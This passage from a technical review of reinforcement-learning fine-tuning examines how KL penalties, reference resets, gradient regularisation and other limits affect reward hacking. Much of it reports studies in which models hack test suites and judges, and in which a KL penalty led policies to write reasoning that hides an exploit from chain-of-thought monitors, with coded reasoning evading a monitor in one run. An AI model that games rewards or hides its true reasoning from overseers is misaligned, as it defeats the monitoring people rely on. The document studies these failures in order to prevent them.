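The evidence on hacking is also stronger than the evidence on breakdown, because it comes from several models, scorers and research groups. On breakdown, Liao and colleagues show one pair of curves, and Kaddour used a tiny model and a different reference point. The image-question experiments described earlier, in which a larger KL penalty prevented a reward collapse, are better evidence that the penalty can stabilise a large model. But a penalty does not always prevent breakdown. The run that collapsed within five updates had a penalty of 0.001, and in the *INTELLECT-2* experiments a stronger penalty only delayed the collapse.

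### What the penalty costs

A penalty that slows the learning of exploits also slows the learning of everything else the reference model rarely does. Suppose an honest solution starts out with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the alternatives earn nothing. At β = 0.2, the optimal policy would produce that solution only about 1.5% of the time. At β = 0.04, it would do so close to 100% of the time, so the main drawback is the extra training time needed to get there.

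If the reference model often makes mistakes that the scorer accepts, accuracy can suffer even when the policy reaches the optimum. Li and colleagues saw this in the multiplication experiment, where training with β = 0.3 preserved mistakes that training without a penalty removed.

At the much smaller values that developers use for mathematics, the differences are slight. *AGPO* (2026), a paper from the Chinese retailer JD, compared three settings of the penalty on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The table gives the percentage of problems the model solved with a single response.

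| β | MATH | OlympiadBench-style problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.2 | 38.6 | 30.1 | 11.2 |
| 0.0005 | 76.8 | 38.0 | 29.2 | 10.3 |
| 0.001 | 76.3 | 37.4 | 28.5 | 10.0 |

Accuracy fell slightly with each increase in β on all of these tests, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a single test. When the model had 256 attempts per problem, it performed almost equally well at every setting. But the paper also reports that performance declined noticeably at β = 0 when training continued for hundreds of updates, so the advantage of setting β to 0 may depend on stopping training before this decline.

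*iGRPO* (2026) found that small penalties gave marginally better results than none, but the researchers dropped the penalty anyway to save computation. Using it requires keeping the reference model available and running it on every sampled response, which adds substantial computation for long reasoning. Periodically resetting the reference model also gives a policy more room to change, and Ackermann and colleagues got better results from this than from lowering β.

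### Which developers use it

Many published recipes for reasoning models now omit the penalty. *DAPO* was an early example in 2025, dropping it to let policies move further from the starting model. The Chinese company Z.ai also left the penalty out of GRPO when it trained GLM-4.5. The Allen Institute for AI did the same for Olmo 3, and reported that removing the penalty allows freer updates and had not led to over-optimisation or instability.

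That last finding depends on the rewards that the institute used. When Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 3 models on tests with deliberate loopholes, the models did learn to hack, and a penalty of up to 0.02 usually failed to prevent it. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale set β to zero by default even with judge models, because they saw no benefit from a penalty. Omitting the penalty is more surprising with judge models than with program-checked answers, since the penalty was supposed to protect judge models from being exploited.

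Other developers have kept some form of KL penalty. Moonshot AI's Kimi models use one that measures distance from the policy that sampled the current batch, so it is more like Kaddour's penalty than one that measures distance from the starting model. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses the corrected estimator from the previous section, and its developers report that a weak penalty, or none, can improve results in mathematics. *INTELLECT-2* used β = 0.001. Liao and colleagues used 0.0001 and consider even that small a penalty necessary.

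Both sides have training runs that support their position, but those runs differ in length as well as in reward. Removing the penalty speeds up learning and lowers cost from the first updates, while the decline that *AGPO* reports appeared only after hundreds of updates. A developer who compares values of β in short trial runs will therefore tend to choose zero.

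## How the penalty can separate a model's reasoning from its exploit

A KL penalty applies to every token the policy writes, including the reasoning before its answer. Developers use this reasoning to catch exploits that the reward accepts, often by having another model read it. The UK AI Security Institute found that a penalty can undermine this check. Policies trained with a penalty still learned to hack, but more of them wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem than policies trained without one.

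### The experiment

Golechha and colleagues first saw the effect in the programming runs described in the previous section, although the system prompt required the policies' reasoning to match their output. They had only one pair of runs for each of two Olmo models. For Olmo 7B, their post reports similar hacking rates with and without the penalty, but one of the researchers later commented that this model had not learned to hack at β = 0. The Olmo 32B pair is therefore the better evidence.

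The same researchers at the institute (UK AISI) followed this up in June 2026 with *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*. Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The policies again worked on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, which the prompt described. The researchers kept only problems that the model solved less than 2% of the time, so a policy could rarely earn the reward without exploiting a loophole.

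The experiment compared Olmo 32B training runs with three random seeds at β = 0 and at β = 0.02, all else equal. A language model then judged whether the reasoning in each response matched the code. It counted a response as unfaithful if the policy hacked without reasoning about it, or reasoned about hacking but did not hack.

The penalty made the reasoning less faithful in all three seeds. In a single repeat with Qwen-2.5-32B, about 70% of the reasoning was unfaithful without the penalty and nearly 100% with it. UK AISI suggests that Qwen's rate was high even without the penalty because its earlier training had included correct reasoning on similar problems.

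The researchers do not report checking the judge against human labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but an error that affected both settings equally would not explain the difference between them. The finding also applies only to some models. The GPT-OSS policies learned to write two separate stretches of reasoning and described the exploit in one of them.

### Why a small penalty can change the reasoning

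UK AISI treats the penalty as a small extra reward on every token. For a token t that follows the text s, this reward is

−β · log( π(t | s) / π_ref(t | s) )

The KL reward for a token is negative when the policy gives that token a higher probability than the reference model does. Reasoning that looks like the reference model's ordinary work therefore receives almost no penalty.

Suppose the reference model reasons about using an exploit in 0.1% of its responses, and then uses it in half of those. In the other 99.9%, it reasons about solving the problem, and then uses the exploit in one in 10,000 of those. The table compares two policies that always use the exploit, ignoring any other change in wording.

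| Reasoning before the exploit | Divergence in the reasoning | Divergence in the code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the exploit | 6.9 nats | 0.7 nats | 7.6 nats |
| Describes an honest attempt | 0.0 nats | 9.2 nats | 9.2 nats |

At β = 0.02, the 6.9 nats reduce the reward by only 0.14 points, while passing the tests adds 4. But both policies earn those 4 points, because the tests check only the code. When a policy can hack equally well after either kind of reasoning, the task reward is the same for both, and even a small penalty can determine which kind it writes.

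A penalty based on the totals in the table would favour describing the exploit. But GRPO's token-level loss penalises each token only for its own divergence, so it pushes the reasoning away from describing the exploit without counting the 9.2 nats that appear later in the code. A penalty in the reward would count those nats, so it might do less harm to the reasoning. UK AISI used a GRPO-style penalty and did not compare it with a penalty in the reward.

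The measured divergence weakly supports this account. The reasoning tokens stayed much closer to the reference model in a run with unfaithful reasoning than in a run where the researchers rewarded faithfulness. But reasoning that describes an ordinary attempt would resemble the reference model's reasoning regardless of why the model produced it.

At β = 0.02, the penalty contributed about 2–3% of the total loss. UK AISI argues that this is enough, citing *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud, 2025) as evidence that a 1% share can constrain a policy, but the paper does not give the 1% figure. The paper describes training a small GPT-2 model to add numbers one digit longer than those it had learned on, with a penalty coefficient of 5, 250 times UK AISI's β. Success depended on a few tokens where the model had to depart from its habits, such as the comma before an extra digit. Under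 the ordinary penalty, the probability of getting these tokens right often fell back to its starting level. The experiment shows that a KL penalty can hold back particular tokens, but not that a very small one can.

### When the exploit needs no reasoning

If a policy has to work out an exploit in writing, responses that describe the exploit earn more reward, and the extra reward should outweigh the penalty. UK AISI therefore expects the reasoning to separate from the exploit only when the policy can hack without working out the exploit in writing.

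| Can the policy hack without written reasoning? | KL penalty? | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Hacks and describes the exploit |
| Yes | Yes | Hacks and describes an honest attempt |
| Yes | No | Usually describes the exploit, but the reasoning may drift |

The three exploits in these experiments met that condition. Each worked on every problem, so a policy could memorise them. When a reader deleted all the reasoning from one of the models released by Golechha and colleagues, the model still hacked in 20 out of 20 samples. It wrote the exploit correctly but failed badly at solving the problem.

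More complicated exploits may not always need written reasoning either. When UK AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini tasks with known loopholes and asked them to find the exploits without reasoning first, the models almost always succeeded. The test did not measure how often they would do so unasked.

The last row of the table has the weakest support, because several models have hacked without describing the exploit even when there was no penalty. Qwen-2.5-32B did so in most of its responses. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on varied programming tasks without a KL penalty. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" before hacking, while Kimi K2.5 hacked without ever saying it would.

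Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, found the same separation in Qwen2.5-7B. Their mathematics task accepted any negative number as well as the correct answer. The policy learned to write plausible reasoning with correct intermediate steps, then give an answer that exploited the flaw. The training settings they list include no KL coefficient.

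This behaviour therefore does not require a penalty. Without one, the outcome probably depends on how the model reasoned before training and on random drift, since the task reward favours neither kind of reasoning. Memorisation alone cannot explain the Olmo 32B result, because the exploits were just as easy to memorise at β = 0, where the policies mostly described them.

### Removing the penalty from the reasoning

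The simplest remedy is to set β to zero, but developers may want to use the penalty so that the policy's writing stays readable. UK AISI tried applying the penalty only to the output tokens, which in these tasks were the code. This roughly halved the rate of unfaithful reasoning.

The explanation above does not account for the half that remained. When the penalty is in the loss but does not apply to the reasoning tokens, nothing directly discourages the policy from describing the exploit, so the policy should have behaved much as it did at β = 0. Shared weights may be responsible, since an update that keeps the code close to the reference model's can also change the reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports a similar effect in another setting, where training a model to produce safe-looking outputs can also make its reasoning look safe, even when the monitor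 has no access to the reasoning.

### Rewarding faithful reasoning

UK AISI also kept the penalty on all tokens and deducted 0.5 points whenever the judge found a mismatch between the reasoning and the code. Nearly all the reasoning then became faithful. At β = 0.02, half a point offsets the penalty on 25 nats of divergence, so it is not surprising that the deduction outweighed the penalty. The policy kept hacking, which still earned 4 points, but its reasoning now described what it was doing.

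The same judge supplied the deduction and measured the result, so its score is a proxy reward, and a policy could learn to satisfy the judge without becoming more faithful. Earlier work by OpenAI showed that training against a monitor can produce reasoning that hides bad behaviour from it. The incentive here is different because the deduction penalises concealment, not the hack itself. However, the researchers are unsure whether rewarding faithfulness directly could have harmful side effects, for example on monitoring.

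Anwar and colleagues tested a reward that needs no judge. It measures how much a response's own reasoning z helps to predict its output o, compared with the reasoning from the other responses to the same prompt x:

log π(o | z, x) − log[ (1/G) Σₖ π(o | zₖ, x) ]

The sum covers all G responses in the group, including the one being scored. Suppose an output has a probability of 80% after its own reasoning and 5% after the reasoning in each of the other 15 responses. The average is 9.7%, so the score is about 2.1 nats. The researchers then divided the score by the output's length and capped the resulting reward.

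They added this to a reward for passing the tests and another for reasoning that a monitor considered honest. Without the new term, the policies learned to hack while deceiving the monitor. With it, hacking disappeared during training on a programming task and never developed on the mathematics task. On a third task, translating mathematical statements into a formal language, hacking became less common but did not stop.

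When the term's weight was too high, the policies solved fewer problems, and a smaller model raised its score by writing degenerate answers. Policies can also game the term. After prompts explained the scoring to GPT-OSS-120B, the share of responses that stated the answer at least twice in the reasoning rose from 3.8% to between 26% and 55%, although a judge classed only about 1% as deliberate gaming. In a separate experiment that rewarded misleading the monitor, one run developed coded reasoning that the monitor could not follow. That run earned the highest score on the new term, but its accuracy collapsed.

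This reward might do little against the exploits in the institute's experiments. If every response in a group contains the same exploit, the exploit is equally predictable from any of the group's reasoning, so describing it adds nothing to the score. The reward would probably have to be introduced before the exploit spread to every response.

### Open hackers did worse on other tests

Making a policy describe its exploits may worsen its behaviour in other settings. UK AISI gave the trained models tests unrelated to programming, such as scenarios where a model could disrupt monitoring of its behaviour or frame a colleague. Models that had hacked with fully faithful reasoning behaved badly about three times as often as those that had hacked with unfaithful reasoning.

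The difference appeared in the model trained without a penalty and also in the one trained with both a penalty and the deduction for mismatches, so a weaker constraint on the policy cannot fully explain it. The researchers suggest that a policy that repeatedly reasons about cheating may come to treat cheating as part of its character, while one that produces a memorised exploit learns something narrower.

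The threefold difference behind this trade-off may amount to only a few percentage points. For the earlier runs where, as in this study, the models learned about the exploits only from the prompt, the highest average misalignment rate that Golechha and colleagues list is 8.6%. They also warn that misalignment could be harder to detect in a model that does not reason openly about its goals, so some of the gap might come from the tests missing bad behaviour rather than from the models having less of it.

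Describing an exploit does not always lead to wider misalignment. Yudelson and Ivanov trained a GPT-OSS-120B policy that wrote openly about cheating but showed almost no misalignment beyond reward hacking. Their tasks required more varied exploits, and they had not told the model about them in advance, so several differences could explain the result.

### How far the finding extends

The institute's study is preliminary, with few runs and a narrow task. Its three exploits were easy to use and worked everywhere, but a developer who filters training tasks carefully might leave only exploits that require reasoning. UK AISI suggests testing larger models and more realistic tasks next.

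It is also unclear how many leading developers train under these conditions, since companies with closed models mostly do not publish such details. The effect may differ even among developers that use a KL penalty. Moonshot AI's version, for example, would not keep pulling the reasoning back to the starting model, because its reference point moves with the policy.

Some developers say they avoid training on a model's reasoning so that monitors can rely on it. UK AISI argues that a KL penalty on reasoning tokens counts as training on the reasoning, and that developers who say they avoid this should disclose the penalty. On-policy distillation raises the same issue, because the teacher model scores every token of the student's output, including its reasoning.

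## Reference resets, gradient regularisation and other limits on the policy

A KL penalty towards the starting model penalises the policy for moving away from that model throughout the run, even when the changes have improved it. To let the policy move further, a trainer can instead update the reference model as the policy changes, or steer training away from weights where a small change would alter the reward a lot. Simpler limits only restrict how fast, how narrowly or how long the policy learns.

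### Moving the reference model

With reference resets, training starts with the usual KL penalty towards the starting model. Every R updates, the trainer freezes a copy of the current policy and uses it as the new reference model. Ackermann and colleagues used R = 200 in most of their experiments with resets.

Suppose that each round of training reaches its exact optimum. The first round multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. The second round starts from that result and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After i rounds, the policy is

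π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( i · r(y)/β ) = π_ref(y) · exp( r(y) / (β/i) )

where π_ref is the original reference model and ∝ means "proportional to". This is also the optimum of a single run with a fixed reference and a penalty weight of β/i. Five rounds at β = 0.3, for example, have the same ideal result as one long run at β = 0.06.

Resets therefore put no limit on total drift. In the earlier example of a hard prompt, the starting model uses an exploit 0.09% of the time and nothing else earns the point. At β = 0.3, the ideal policy would exploit 2.5% of the time after one round, 41% after two and 95% after three. Once the exploit is common, the next reset makes it part of the reference model, and the penalty then makes it harder to remove.

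### Why a smaller β did not match resets

If the ideal optimum were all that mattered, developers could lower β instead of resetting the reference. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. They used a large reward model instead of human judges, as Gao and colleagues did, both to label the proxy's training data and to supply the true reward.

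Pythia 1B, a small open model, reached a higher true reward with resets than with a KL penalty towards the starting model at any constant β. In one comparison, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a run without them at β = 0.06 had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 updates, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was much higher with resets.

Ackermann and colleagues also tried a schedule that kept the original reference model but lowered the penalty to β/i in round i. If every round reached its optimum, this would produce the same policies as resets. The schedule did better than a constant β but worse than resets. They think that resets keep the policy near the good region it found in the previous round, whereas the schedule keeps pulling it towards the starting model. Real training rounds also stop short of their optimum, so the two methods can produce different policies.

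The table shows how often the large reward model preferred the policy's summary to the human-written one.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets gave large gains on three models and none on the fourth, which already did well with a fixed reference. Resets also need many more updates. Longer rounds generally gave better results, but the researchers found that R = 400 required too much compute.

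### Resets when the reward is correct

Moving the reference can help even if the scorer has no flaw. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, construct a problem where the starting model produces a top-scoring response at least one time in six. Plain policy-gradient training first makes top-scoring responses extremely rare, although the average reward rises throughout, and then needs an enormous number of updates to recover them. Both their rarity and the number of updates grow exponentially as the required reward gets closer to the maximum.

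The softmax dynamics described earlier suggest how this can happen. Suppose the best response gets a reward of 1, a more common response gets 0.9 and all the others get 0. At first, both responses have above-average rewards, but the common one gains probability faster because the policy samples it more often. By the time the average reward approaches 0.9 and the common response stops gaining probability, the best response may be too rare for the policy to sample.

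A fixed reference does not prevent this. To get within a small distance of the maximum reward, β must be small too, and such a weak penalty pulls back noticeably only after the best response has almost vanished. With resets, β can stay large because the gains add up over the rounds. If every round gets close enough to its optimum, the final policy falls short of the maximum reward by at most

β · log(2C) / T

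where T is the number of rounds and C is the average number of samples the starting model needs to produce a top-scoring response. With C = 6, β = 0.3 and ten rounds, the shortfall is under 0.08 points.

Huang and colleagues prove full convergence only for simple policies that adjust weights on fixed features. They extend the result to simplified versions of PPO, GRPO and the method behind Moonshot AI's Kimi models, all with a moving reference. The theory also assumes the reward is correct, so the guarantee covers finding exploits that earn the top score as well as real solutions.

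The reference can move as often as every batch, as in Kaddour's experiments with a tiny transformer. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) tests a similar penalty on larger language models, without ordinary clipping. Training remained stable in settings where plain policy gradients and CISPO collapsed. An 8-billion-parameter model reached 50% training accuracy after about 200 updates, compared with about 640 for clipped GRPO. These results concern stability and speed, and a reference that moves this often does little to limit slow drift towards an exploit.

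### Resets as a repair

Some developers reset the reference only when a problem appears during training. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model at NVIDIA on mathematics, programming, science questions, puzzles and instruction following. When they extended the first stage of training, scores on Codeforces, a set of programming contest problems, suddenly dropped. The researchers replaced the reference with a more recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's stored averages, and scores then improved again. They did the same when progress stalled or the KL divergence jumped.

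Their explanation is that the KL term can come to dominate the loss and slow learning. However, they used β = 0.0001, at which a divergence of 100 nats adds a penalty of only 0.01 points. The penalty could still have dominated if most advantages were close to zero, or if the k3 estimator occasionally produced extreme values. Clearing the optimiser's averages may also have helped, since stale averages can make Adam take oversized steps. They always reset the reference and cleared the averages together, so we cannot tell from their runs which change mattered.

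### How gradient regularisation works

In the TL;DR runs, the gradient norm jumped after each reset and fell once the reward had levelled off. As the norm fell, the proxy reward model became more accurate on the policy's current summaries. Ackermann and colleagues concluded that resets work partly by moving the policy to regions where the gradient is small, and that training could target such regions directly.

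Let L(θ) be the training loss, which is minus the average proxy reward. Gradient regularisation minimises

L(θ) + (γ/2) · ‖∇L(θ)‖²

where ‖∇L(θ)‖ is the gradient norm and γ sets the strength of the regularisation. It contains no reference model, so the policy can move any distance from its starting point as long as it ends somewhere flat, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward.

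Computing the gradient of the second term exactly would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. The trainer estimates it from two ordinary gradients instead:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ at the current weights θ.
2. Move the weights temporarily to θ + h · g₁, where h is a small number, and compute the gradient g₂ there from the same responses.
3. Restore the original weights and update them using g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/h.

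The two gradients differ only if the surface is curved. The extra term changes the update in proportion to the curvature, and is zero if the gradients are the same.

In the mathematics experiments, γ and h were both 0.001, so g₁ cancels out and the update is g₂. The trainer moves to a nearby point with a slightly worse reward, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. The extra gradient adds little to the total training time. On eight GPUs, it lengthened an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

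### Why flatness might keep the reward accurate

The argument for gradient regularisation starts from the finding in earlier work on supervised learning that penalising the gradient norm favours flat maxima. At a flat maximum, small changes to the weights barely affect the proxy reward, so small changes to the response should barely affect it either. If the true reward also changes slowly between similar responses, then two similar responses with very different proxy scores cannot both be scored correctly. A policy at a flat maximum rarely produces such pairs, so it avoids errors of this kind.

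The third step has a precise form. Suppose two responses at most a distance δ apart differ in true reward by at most Lδ (here L is a constant, unrelated to the loss). Let P be the probability that two sampled responses are this close and yet differ in proxy reward by more than K, with K greater than Lδ. The proxy's Bradley–Terry loss, which measures how badly it predicts preferences between pairs, then exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

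2 · ( σ(K) − σ(Lδ) )² · P

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). For example, if K = 2, Lδ = 0.2 and 10% of pairs are of this kind, the excess loss is at least 0.022. Making such pairs rarer lowers this minimum, but the proxy may still make errors of other kinds.

The second step is the weakest for language models. Its proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space, that the policy adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size around an average response, and that the proxy reward is smooth. Text has no such space. Similarity of meaning is the obvious substitute, but it can violate the assumption about the true reward. For example, 408 and 409 are almost the same answer to 17 × 24, but only 408 is correct. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge both problems and rely on experiments to show that the method works for language models.

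The most direct test measured the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss on summaries the policy generated during training. Stronger gradient regularisation lowered this loss, and the strongest settings brought it below its starting value. This did not happen in the experiments with a KL penalty or resets.

### Results with reward models

In the main comparison, Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to follow instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences for training the reward model and judged the final responses against reference answers. The table gives the win rates.

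| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation had the highest win rate at every model size, but its lead was large only at 3B. Reference resets did worse than an ordinary KL penalty at 3B, so their success on TL;DR does not carry over to every task.

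The researchers repeated the whole process, including training a new reward model, twice more for the 1.5B model. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty in all three runs. With the most accurate reward model, resets did best, at 42.4%, against 40.2% for gradient regularisation and 38.5% for the KL penalty. This fits the idea that gradient regularisation helps most when the reward model is weak.

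In the paper's appendix, however, gradient regularisation reached a win rate of at most 58.4% in single runs of Pythia 1B on TL;DR, below the 62.2% that GRPO with a fixed KL penalty achieved in the main TL;DR experiments. The runs may have differed in length, so this is weak evidence. In the appendix runs, disturbing all the weights in step 2, rather than only the transformer blocks, reduced the win rate from 58.4% to 49.1% at the same γ.

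### Results with a model judge

The clearest case of hacking came from the GSM8K word problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored each solution from 1 to 5. The judge was given the correct answer, but policies still learned to fool it with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. The table gives true accuracy on the test set and, for comparison, includes results from policies trained on a program's checks.

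| Method | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 20.7% | 1.9% | 52.1% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 67.8% | 56.2% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the 1.5B policy's performance collapsed. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 prevented the collapse, so a penalty can sometimes protect against a flawed judge. In the experiment described earlier, β values from 0 to 0.1 made little difference, but the two experiments used different judges, tasks and reward scales.

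The comparison between the two regularisers is less certain. The 1.5B figures come from single runs, and the researchers took β and γ from their earlier experiments without tuning them for this task, though they tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and found the higher one better. The 0.5B results are averages over three seeds, and the gap with the judge (41.0% against 24.2%) is too large for variation between seeds to explain.

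Gradient regularisation also helped when a program checked the answers. On MATH, a set of harder problems, training without regularisation improved accuracy at every difficulty level for 250 updates. Accuracy on the hardest level then fell from 15.2% to 14.3% by update 1,000. With gradient regularisation it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%, and overall accuracy ended at 57.6%, compared with 54.8% without it.

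### Flat but wrong

In the GSM8K run without regularisation, the gradient norm rose just as the policy began to hack the judge. Ackermann and colleagues take this as support for their view that exploits tend to be sharp maxima.

The one-prompt softmax model may explain this more simply. If an exploit with probability p earns one point and every alternative earns nothing, the gradient for its logit is p(1 − p). This is the same factor as in the abstention experiments, and it peaks when p is one half. The gradient norm would then rise during any rapid change in behaviour, including a switch to honest solutions. A rising norm is a good reason to read the policy's responses, but it is not enough to identify hacking.

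The formula also shows why an exploit can look safe once the policy has fully learned it. When the slide-making agent called its review tool on every turn, nearly all its responses earned the same reward, so the gradient was close to zero and gradient regularisation would have had almost nothing to penalise. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the proxy has a flat but wrong maximum, the method might even cause hacking, and the gradient norm could then mislead developers who monitor it. They did not see this in their experiments. Exploits that work on every prompt regardless of wording, such as rewriting a test file, seem the most likely to produce a flat maximum.

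### Simpler limits

Clipping, learning rates, entropy control and early stopping are easier to use and already part of many training runs. Each one limits something different.

| Method | What it limits | Failure it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Changes to token probabilities within one batch | Gradual drift over many batches |
| Lower or decaying learning rate | The size of each step, and with decay the total distance | Slow adoption of an exploit |
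| Entropy control | How concentrated the policy becomes | Hacking in varied wording |
| Early stopping | The length of training, and so total drift | Hacking that the chosen measurement misses |

Clipping did not stop the slide-making agent's drift. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, clipping has the narrower role of reducing noise from very large importance ratios, while the KL penalty determines which policy is best in each round. They therefore recommend using both, with tighter clipping when the penalty is stronger.

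### Learning rates

Lowering the learning rate can prevent a sudden collapse. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports a run that trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems at a constant learning rate. The reward peaked near step 200 and was almost zero by step 280. The paper attributes the collapse to large updates late in training, when advantage estimates can become unreliable. The collapse did not occur with a schedule that raised the learning rate over the first tenth of training, then lowered it along a cosine curve to 15% of its peak.

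Such a schedule also limits how far the weights can move. The learning rate averages about 57% of its peak over the run, so if each step is roughly the size of the learning rate, the weights can move at most about 57% as far as they could at a constant peak rate. But the evidence is one collapsed run with no known exploit.

A fixed schedule may slow learning when nothing is wrong. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, instead use changes in the length of the policy's responses, which they find give early warning of instability, to decide when to lower the learning rate. They observed that gradient noise grows with the mismatch between the sampling and training programs, and that correcting the importance ratios may not be enough in long runs. Lowering the learning rate as the noise grew kept training stable and the mismatch at a safe level.

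It is less clear whether a lower learning rate also prevents hacking. In the softmax model with small steps, halving the rate makes the policy follow the same path at half the speed, for both the exploit and the honest solution. Hacking starts later, but the policy learns no more before then. Larger steps can change the outcome as well as the timing. In the multiplication experiment, the share of hacks fell slightly on average at one Adam learning rate but rose sharply at ten times that rate.

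### Entropy control

When a policy narrows to a few responses, training has little variety left to compare. *Scaling Up RL* tested three ways to prevent this in GRPO: a KL penalty of 0.0001, "clip-higher" from *DAPO*, and an entropy bonus that switched on or off to keep entropy near a target. Clip-higher raises the upper clipping limit, for example from 1.2 to 1.4, so that rare tokens can gain probability faster. All three methods reduced the fall in entropy, though the bonus needed careful tuning.

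More entropy was not always better. In the same project, a tighter lower clipping limit raised entropy but worsened results. Verma went through several versions of a search agent whose entropy first collapsed and later exploded, and found that clip-higher alone was not enough. A later version used Clip-Cov, which leaves out of the update some of the tokens that have both a high advantage and a high probability.

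Those tokens matter because increasing a probability that is already high narrows the distribution. In a choice between two tokens, increasing the more likely one from 90% to 95% lowers entropy from 0.33 to 0.20 nats, while increasing the less likely one from 10% to 15% raises entropy to 0.42 nats.

Entropy measures the variety of responses, not their quality. A policy that words the same exploit in eight equally likely ways has an entropy of 2.08 nats over its responses, while one that divides its responses equally between two correct solutions has only 0.69. This is why training with an entropy bonus still produced gibberish in the early sentiment experiment.

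Miao, Zhang and colleagues found in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* that a quantity they call energy loss, measured in the model's final layer, rises during training and rises excessively when a policy hacks its reward model. Subtracting a penalty for this rise from the reward reduced hacking in their experiments. They interpret the method as a form of entropy regularisation, but unlike a plain entropy bonus, it targets a symptom they have linked to hacking.

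### Early stopping

Stopping a run limits total drift without changing any update, but it is difficult to know when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a method for platforms that train many models at once, which stops a job when scores on held-out evaluations show over-optimisation. In the paper's tests, evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%. The training loss could not replace these evaluations because it never rose in either healthy or hacking runs. The paper's workloads had a preset share of hacking jobs, so real runs might be harder to classify.

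Saved checkpoints make infrequent evaluations less harmful when performance declines slowly. Suppose true reward follows the curve from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and peaks after 1,000 updates. A developer who saves and evaluates a checkpoint every 900 updates would still have one with at least about 90% of the peak gain.

How well early stopping compares with a KL penalty depends on the signal used to decide when to stop. All the AlpacaFarm runs above stopped early based on their win rate during training, and the 3B model still did better with a KL penalty (52.8%) than without one (44.2%). By contrast, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. With an ordinary reward model, this gave better results than a KL penalty, which, according to the paper, left the policy too little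 room to improve.

A developer might also try to predict when to stop training. *SimHack* learns from a few small training runs how hacking spreads between prompts, then simulates larger runs. For Qwen3-4B, its predictions of the median step at which hacking took over were off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same recipe were off by 23.5%, because the timing varies so much between repetitions that a single trial run is a poor guide to when the next one should stop.

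The order of the training prompts can change how long training can run before hacking takes over. Orders chosen with the help of *SimHack* delayed that point by 96.6% on average, compared with four ordinary orders, one of which was random. Nearly doubling the safe training time raised accuracy without hacking, measured just before hacking took over, by only 4.7% in relative terms. Starting with easy problems, a common choice, led to hacking earlier than many of the alternatives did, possibly because it leaves the hard problems, where honest solutions are rare, until the end.

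## Repairing the reward while training goes on

A KL penalty penalises the policy for moving towards an exploit but leaves the exploit's reward in place, whereas repairing the reward removes the incentive to move. In the earlier example of a hard prompt, the reference model used an exploit 0.09% of the time, and the optimal policy at β = 0.02 used it almost always. If a repaired scorer gives the exploit zero, like any other wrong answer, the optimal policy uses it 0.09% of the time at every β above zero.

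Developers seldom know all of a scorer's flaws before training, so they have to anticipate them or find them in the policy's own responses.

### Paying bonuses only for correct answers

Many rewards add a bonus for format, brevity or tool use to the points for a correct answer. A policy may then collect the bonus without doing the task, as the slide-making agent did with its always-successful review tool. A correctness gate withholds the bonus from wrong answers. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the bonus, the two rewards are

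ungated: r = c + b

gated: r = c · (1 + b)

Suppose a policy can either attempt the problem carefully or concentrate on the bonus.

| Approach | Chance of a correct answer | Bonus | Average ungated reward | Average gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful attempt | 20% | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Collecting the bonus | 0% | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

Without the gate, training favours the useless approach. With it, that approach earns nothing.

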